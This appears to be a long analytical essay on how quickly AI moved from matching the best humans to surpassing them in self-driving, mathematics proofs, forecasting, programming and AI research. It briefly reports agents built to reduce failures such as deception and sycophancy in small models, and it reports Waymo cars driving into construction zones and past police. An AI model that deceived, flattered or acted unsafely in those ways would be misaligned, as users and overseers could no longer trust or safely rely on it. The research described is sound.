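Waymo's results do not carry over to other companies. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis on many of the same San Francisco streets. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared about one million miles of early driving there by Waymo with about 750,000 by Cruise. Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human drivers in the comparison, and Cruise crashed significantly more often.

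In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person along the road. Cruise ended its driverless service that October. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate Cruise's crash rate for their whole study period because the company had not published enough mileage data.

### Freeways and unusual situations

Waymo's published comparisons all exclude freeways, where it has driven relatively little. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, which the department called "an imminent hazard to public safety". A video also showed a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo told Fortune that no collisions or injuries resulted.

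Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Carscoops reported at the end of November that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

This is consistent with the low crash rate. Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles in ordinary traffic and a driverless car has 0.7. Suppose also that both meet ten confusing road closures per million miles, and that people crash at one closure in 1,000 and the driverless car at one in 50. The closures add 0.01 crashes per million miles for people and 0.2 for the car. The car still has 78% fewer crashes overall, even though it is 20 times as likely to crash at a closure.

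Constant attention and quick reactions help in ordinary driving, which also provides plenty of training examples. At an unusual road closure, a driver has to work out what the cones or a police car's movements mean, which most people can do the first time. Waymo's cars can ask a remote worker for help, but only if they detect that they need it. Because the cars share software, if one misreads a closure, the next may too. KataGo's strong average record in Go similarly hid a mistake that the program made repeatedly.

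Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't raise its crash rate, but the people working there would still want it stopped.

### The length of the interval

Waymo was already well ahead of average drivers when it published its first substantial comparison, so nobody observed when it reached parity. It is even harder to establish whether Waymo is ahead of the best drivers. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or about 880,000 miles each. At Waymo's injury crash rate, a person would have about a 55% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Many careful drivers do, but one such lifetime is too little evidence to show that a driver is as safe as Waymo.

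| Comparison | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes on city streets, against average drivers | Before December 2023; Waymo was already ahead | Waymo announces 85% fewer over 7.1 million miles, December 2023 (later revised to 80%) | unmeasured; at most about 3 years if parity came after public service began in 2020 |
| Injury crashes on city streets, against the best drivers | Not measured | Not measured | unmeasured |
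| Deaths on city streets | Not shown | None | not begun |
| Freeways | Not shown | None | not begun |

In the first row, clear superiority over average drivers means 80% fewer injury crashes. An earlier study found that Google's test cars had a 64% lower crash rate than human drivers by 2017. Starting the interval then would make it at least six years long, but those cars had people ready to prevent crashes. If parity must cover freeways as well as city streets, the interval has not begun.

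## Mathematics

AI has progressed quickly in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in days, whereas a fleet of cars has to drive for years before its crash record means much. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any high school competition problems in 2024. In November 2026, a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

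### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Contestants must write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

| Date | System | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepMind's AlphaGeometry | 25 of 30 past geometry problems | 25.9 for an average gold medallist |
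| July 2024 | DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 points | 29 needed for gold |
| July 2025 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI models, separately | 35 of 42 points each | 35 needed for gold; five contestants had full marks |
| July 2026 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu systems, separately | Full marks | 7 of 666 contestants had full marks |

Over time, the AI systems worked under conditions closer to those of the contest. AlphaGeometry handled only geometry. One part deduced everything that followed from the given facts, and when that did not solve the problem, a language model suggested an extra point or line to draw. For the 2024 contest, people translated the problems into a formal language by hand, and the AI took up to three days to solve some of them. The 2025 models read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the official time limit. Neither solved the sixth problem,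 so they matched a gold medallist but not the best contestants.

The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced their perfect scores in July 2026, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The human figure for that year comes from NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. A perfect score equals the best contestants' result, but the contest can no longer measure how far ahead a system is because no higher score is possible. The contestants are also teenagers, so matching the best of them is not the same as matching the best mathematicians.

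### How AI finds and checks proofs

A model trained only to imitate text can write something that looks like a proof and is wrong. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers instead rewards it for being right:

1. The model attempts a problem several times, say 16, and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. A program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If four are correct, the average is 0.25.
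3. Training makes the correct attempts more likely, since they scored 0.75 above the average, and the others less likely.
4. The process repeats on many other problems. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be hard but not too hard.

Models trained this way tend to write longer reasoning, because attempts that test an idea and go back after a mistake are right more often. The models can then spend hours on one problem.

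A correct final answer can still rest on a bad argument, and many research problems have no short answer to check. Formal proof checking verifies the argument itself. In Lean, the most widely used system, a mathematician or model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. An AI agent can propose a step, read Lean's error message and try again. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes such an agent, which had solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by May 2026. People still have to confirm that the theorem as coded means what they intended.

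Reliable checking also makes it worthwhile to run many agents at once. If one attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one proof. Without a checker, somebody would have to find that proof among thousands of wrong ones. In practice, agents also share partial results, so they can do better than independent attempts.

### The first open problems

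The first results on open problems were modest. By late May 2025, mathematicians had tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. By that account, AlphaEvolve was at parity with experts in each area, though it covered more areas than any single expert does.

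In 2026, AI began to settle problems that many people had worked on. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, an OpenAI model solved a problem Erdős posed in 1946, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used one of the company's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

Few people expected such fast progress in the following months. In June, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results that cast doubt on AI's promise for the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced its solution three months later.

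### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the official problem can be solved by proving any of four statements, two of which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

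OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of those two statements. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force stirs it into a vortex that spirals inward and becomes long and thin. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, though its energy stays finite.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had developed the general strategy over several years. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, summarises it with an equation N(u) = f, where u is the flow, f is the force and N stands for the laws of motion. The method starts with a well-behaved flow and adds a correction that varies over much shorter distances. A good correction almost satisfies the equation without extra force, so a large change in the flow needs only a tiny change in the force. The next correction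 is finer still and begins closer to the moment of blowup. As a simplified example, suppose each correction adds 1 to the top speed, while the extra forces are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The speed then grows without limit, but the total force never exceeds 1. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this method to produce a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but their total force was not smooth.

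OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It set agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and encouraged groups to try different approaches. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version.

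There is also a 166-page written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the written proof does not correspond to the Lean proof. The theorem depends on the Lean proof, so it still holds, but the Lean check does not show whether the written argument is sound.

### Who deserves the credit

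The rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had used several companies' models to extend the Madrid strategy, and by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They published on 7 September, the night before OpenAI did and earlier than they had planned.

Buckmaster is suspicious because of the method and the timing. Almost nobody else was using smooth forces, and he had been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he describes a meeting on 6 September with OpenAI employees, including Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions and got no answer. He also says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge, who works for a competitor, removed as an author, and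 that Bubeck asked him "Why would you ruin your career?" when he said he might go public. But Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone of it.

Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, that it offered a joint announcement, and that it recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force. It first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had improved its models. A day later, it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. The pair made their breakthrough in mid-August, so the denial covers their most important drafts.

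The methods do not settle the dispute. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI solved the Euler problem in a completely different way from the pair, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. Both sides could have taken that method from the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

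Even on the least favourable reading, OpenAI's agents did something new. In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster had no proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations, only an unchecked one for an easier version. The rumour still helped OpenAI by suggesting that such problems might now be within reach. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in a post quoted by Live Science that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a mere rumour can set off an effort like this.

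### The unforced equations

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that both proofs made heavy use of AI and have Lean versions.

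The Navier–Stokes proof follows a plan that specialists had already outlined and expected to work. The first step is to compute an approximate flow that keeps repeating its shape at ever smaller scales. If each repetition takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. The second step is to prove that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. AI helped carry out the work that people had not managed to finish.

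### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that the important points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. If this is true, the number of primes below any given number stays very close to a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

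In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it improved a related result, raising the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. In October AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that confines the zeros to a narrower strip than mathematicians had been able to prove. Human experts were able to work through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

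Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, and of a generalisation to a larger family of functions, on 20 November, 102 days after Anthropic reported Claude's failure. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the question and steered the search towards a setting where two ideas could be combined. Claude then made what Alpöge considers a crucial suggestion near the end of the proof. The search took months of repeated work by an expert, whereas OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes took four days.

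The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code and has no accompanying paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Somebody reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, explains how volunteers checked it without reading it:

1. They used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
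2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Otherwise, a changed definition somewhere in the 17 million lines could have made the theorem trivial.
4. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

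On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Torres reports that Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

### The invariant subspace problem

When a ball rotates about an axis, points on the axis stay on it, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether, in a certain infinite-dimensional space, every bounded linear operator (a kind of well-behaved transformation) also has an invariant subspace. The trivial cases, the origin alone and the whole space, do not count.

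On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper by Claude that constructs an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. The Spanish-language blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras covered the paper in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). An unreleased model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks. The paper is five pages long, which shows that a proof found by AI need not be too long for people to read.

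### Is this clear superiority?

Buckmaster called the fluid results "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue and Kasparov were roughly equal, and the best chess players still won some games against computers for another eight or nine years. AI's record on famous conjectures looks stronger than Deep Blue's did, because no person had solved these problems.

Open problems are a biased test, however, because they include only questions that people have failed to answer. Suppose two equally good mathematicians each solve a random half of 100 problems. The second will solve about 25 of the 50 that the first could not, despite being no better. This bias matters less when the whole profession has failed to solve the problems for decades, but a list of solved conjectures still cannot show what mathematicians do better than AI.

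The results are impressively broad. In October OpenAI released 377 of them, most from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of reporting by Quanta Magazine. Patel concedes that progress has been greatest in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples. The fluid blowups, the Jacobian conjecture and the invariant subspace problem are all of this kind, since one example was enough to settle each. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many zeros, so no single example could prove it. Its proof is therefore the best evidence that AI's strength extends beyond such problems, though it is also the result to which a human expert seems to have contributed the most.

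There is much less evidence that AI can choose good questions. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or find new fields. People chose every famous problem described above. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where solving well-defined problems is more directly useful.

Exposition is another weakness. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof of the Euler result the "most horrendous" he had ever read. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that a certified answer is not yet a solution, because mathematicians want a proof they can understand and use elsewhere. Tao likewise regards solving problems as a proxy for understanding. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further ideas. These are good reasons not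 to say that AI has surpassed mathematicians at mathematics as a whole. But a chess program can win without being able to explain its moves, so they are weaker reasons to doubt AI's lead at proving theorems.

Cost matters less than it might seem. OpenAI said that a customer would have paid $15 million for the Navier–Stokes effort, enough to employ 100 mathematicians for a year at $150,000 each. People had spent far more than 100 person-years on the problem since Jean Leray's work in 1934. $15 million would be far too much to spend on an ordinary theorem, but most of the October results needed only one prompt.

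The number of failures is harder to assess. OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems in September and solved one, although it moved agents away from the others before the agents had a full chance to solve them. More than half of the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) the agents produced went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Nobody can calculate a success rate for the October results without knowing how many problems OpenAI attempted. Mathematicians do not publish their failures either, so a fair comparison would give AI and mathematicians the same new problems and the same amount of time.

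If clear superhuman performance means that a human partner no longer improves the result, AI has not yet reached it in mathematics. Alpöge's guidance appears to have been important for the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's staff steered the work on Navier–Stokes. The invariant subspace result may have needed less help.

### The length of the intervals

| Task | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
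| Olympiad problems, against the best contestants | Two systems get full marks, July 2026 | Not shown; the contest has no room above full marks | about 5 months, open |
| Olympiad problems, against typical gold medallists | Two models reach the gold threshold, July 2025 | Two systems get full marks, July 2026 | about 1 year |
| Proving or disproving stated conjectures | AlphaEvolve matches what an expert could do in months, May 2025 | Navier–Stokes in September or Riemann in November 2026 | about 16 to 18 months |
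| The same, with a later start | AI proves results across many areas, from early summer 2026 | The same | about 3 to 5 months |
| Mathematical research as a whole | Not reached | None | not begun |

The best available figure for contests is one year, but it is based on AI's lead over gold medallists rather than over the best contestants. Counting from AlphaGeometry's near-parity in January 2024 would make it two and a half years, though AlphaGeometry could do only geometry.

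For research, the later start is closer to parity with the best mathematicians, because many experts could have obtained the AlphaEvolve results. The interval for proving stated conjectures was therefore probably less than a year, assuming that solving famous open problems with some human guidance counts as clear superiority. If AI must solve them without guidance, the interval might end with the invariant subspace result, less than a month later.

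## Forecasting, programming and AI research

Proofs are quick to check, but nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known, and it may take years to learn whether a research idea was worth pursuing. AI matched the best student programmers in 2025 and a team of professional forecasters in 2026. It still does worse than professionals on complete freelance projects, and worse than experienced researchers at choosing between proposals.

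### How Metaculus scores forecasts

The forecasting site Metaculus asks questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Since 2024 it has compared ten professional forecasters with bots, programs that use language models to research a question and estimate probabilities. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. On a yes/no question, the bots' head-to-head score is:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

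Suppose the bots give an event a 65% chance and the professionals give it 75%. If it happens, the bots lose 14 points. If it doesn't, they gain 34, because they gave "no" a 35% chance and the professionals gave it only 25%. The scoring therefore heavily penalizes overconfidence, and forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores of the bot team against the professional team:

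| Round | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes/no question, the bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome a 41% chance and the professionals gave it 50%. They would score −0.26 if they gave it 49.9%. The bots' scores did not improve steadily up to mid-2025, but then the gap almost closed. There was no comparison in the second half of 2025, so the bots may have caught up months before the spring round.

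The summer result was a statistical tie (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about six points either side of zero, so one side could still have a modest lead. But the test would almost certainly have detected a lead as large as the one the professionals had in spring 2025.

The tie was between teams. For the bot team, Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, at −12.08. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the spring, nine had. The best human forecasters therefore still seem slightly ahead of the best bot, although luck strongly affects individual rankings over one season.

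### Open tournaments and superforecasters

Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that as of 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer edition with 661 points to the best person's 621, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026), the first time an AI had won the Cup.

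The win is weaker evidence than the head-to-head rounds. Cup standings add up points over many questions, so they reward forecasters who answer everything and update often, which is much easier for a program than for a person with a job. Also, many of the best human forecasters may not have entered.

A third comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI was statistically indistinguishable from them on its benchmark. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences in question difficulty.

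*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim. It argues that an AI that relies on market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts to news. This is a reasonable objection to treating such a system as an independent forecaster. The company's other evidence is less persuasive. It has not found language models as good as its own forecasters in client work, but it acknowledges that the sample is small. It also cites the professionals' large leads on Metaculus, which had disappeared by spring 2026.

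Alexander also met the founder of an AI forecasting start-up who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the claim, but such claims are poor evidence about AI forecasters in general, since founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

### Why a forecaster's lead may stay small

Even a perfect forecaster cannot reliably predict a coin toss. If the available evidence supports a 75% chance, the best possible forecast is 75%, and such events will still fail to happen a quarter of the time.

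As in poker, a small advantage in forecasting shows reliably only over a long contest. In the earlier example, suppose that 75% is the correct probability for every question. A rival who always says 65% would then score only about 2.3 points less per question, on average, than a forecaster who says 75%. If the questions are independent, the rival would win about one in seven 100-question contests, but would almost never win over 1,000 questions.

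Nobody knows how close today's forecasters are to this limit. A system that found better evidence could be 95% confident of an answer when everyone else is 75% confident, and its lead would then be much larger. But if careful people already use most of the useful evidence, AI could stay only slightly ahead of them indefinitely, and the size of its lead would be a poor measure of its capability.

### Programming contests

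In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer and have five hours to solve a set of problems. Judges run each program on hidden tests. At the 2025 finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. This is good evidence of parity with the best student teams, but as at the Mathematical Olympiad, the contest could not measure a larger lead once the system had a perfect score.

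Longer contests often use problems with no known best answer, such as planning efficient routes, which leaves more room to measure a lead. In July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won a ten-hour final run by the Japanese site AtCoder, and an OpenAI model came second. That December, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder contest. Because this contest was shorter and open to anyone, the win does not show that AI had overtaken the July finalists.

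### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task, usually six times.
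3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half.

The curve has roughly this form, where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^b)

For example, if b were 1 and the time horizon were 27 hours, the agent would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 7 hours, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An agent with a long time horizon can therefore still make frequent mistakes on much shorter tasks. The time horizon also does not measure how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

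Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the original trend, which covered 2019 to 2025. The longest horizon of a public model was about an hour in March 2025. The best models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The exact horizon lengths are uncertain. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The growth rate is more reliable, unless METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

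Equal multiples of task length also differ in difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons was probably easier to achieve than it looks on the chart.

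### From time horizons to parity

A time horizon alone cannot show when AI reached human parity, because it does not measure how often a person would fail at the same task. Direct comparisons are more useful, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster, are especially informative because they rarely have a perfect score.

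The people METR compares AI with are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, so this is parity with skilled workers and not necessarily with the best programmers. They also started each task with little background, and METR likens them to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does far worse on real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs on their internal tasks. Naam's figures imply that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates for the same models on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long.

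These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in what AI can do. Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Employees also know their own code, so a task that takes them 20 minutes might take one of METR's contractors hours. But Naam is probably right about the direction of the difference. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

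### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The index is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

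A score of 41.3% is below parity. Ties count toward the score, so two equally good professionals would each score at least 50% against the other. If evaluators judged a fifth of the pairs equal and each professional won half of the rest, both would score 60%. With the same share of ties, Claude Fable 5.2 would have done better than the professional on 21% of the projects and worse on 59%.

The index may slightly understate how well AI compares with freelancers, since it uses finished professional work and presumably leaves out projects that freelancers abandoned or botched. But these were ordinary freelancers, and matching the best ones would be harder. The index rose almost 39 percentage points in 13 months, so AI could plausibly reach parity with ordinary freelancers within months.

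The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), grading models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects by the standards it applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In a smaller attempt in February, AI had failed every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee. A report that meets two thirds of the requirements may save little time if somebody still has to find and fix the rest.

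### Experiments and research judgement

In 2024, whether AI or people were better at research engineering depended on how much time they had. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024) gave AI agents and human experts seven open-ended machine learning tasks. The best agents, which could try many ideas quickly, scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

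Two years later, that human advantage has at least shrunk, given METR's results on coding and optimisation. AI also helps people with such work more than it did. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to help them speed up a script for training a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot, and it measured people and AI working together, so it doesn't show when AI matched people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but this too is a measure of people and AI working together.

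AI agents have also outperformed researchers on some alignment problems, which concern getting AI systems to behave as intended. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes agents at Anthropic that looked for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But somebody had already chosen the failures and worked out how to measure them, so the agents could test each method and keep what worked. Researchers often spend much of their time on that earlier work.

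Models do much worse when they have to judge research without running it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experts had already labelled, and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, which is barely distinguishable from 60% with only 92 pairs. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a rerun that November in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

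TASTE uses expert opinion as its answer key, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks. That is unlikely to explain the low scores, because models also did badly in other tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

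### The length of the intervals

| Task | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, team of bots against team of professionals | Statistical tie, spring 2026 | Not shown | less than a year, open |
| Forecasting, best bot against best professional | Not shown; four professionals beat every bot in summer 2026 | None | not begun |
| Five-hour programming contests, against the best student teams | OpenAI's system solves 12 problems to 11, September 2025 | Not shown; the contest has no room above 12 | about 15 months, open |
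| Well-specified coding and optimisation tasks, against skilled professionals | By November 2026 | Not shown | open, start unmeasured |
| Freelance projects | Not reached; 41.3% in November 2026 | None | not begun |
| Reducing measurable alignment failures | AI methods beat ideas from 28 researchers, August 2026 | Not shown | about 4 months, open |
| Judging research proposals | Not reached | None | not begun |
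| AI research as a whole | Not reached | None | not begun |

AI may have reached parity in forecasting as early as mid-2025, since nobody ran a comparison between then and the spring round. If parity requires winning an open tournament, AI reached it in September 2026. In research engineering, the interval is two years so far if counted from the two-hour result in RE-Bench, but experts given a full working day were still ahead then. The date of parity is least certain for alignment failures, because the researchers contributed ideas and did not compete under the same conditions as the agents.

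## What makes the interval long or short

AI took about nine years to go from matching the best humans to clearly surpassing them in chess, about one year in Go, and perhaps a few months in proving mathematical conjectures. The table gives the best single estimate for each field. A disputed claim is a parity claim that later tests or critics cast serious doubt on.

| Field | Start | End | Length | Status |
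|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | 2006 | about 9 years | closed |
| Two-player limit hold'em | 2008 | 2015 | about 7 years | closed |
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | 2015 | 2017 | at most 2 years | closed |
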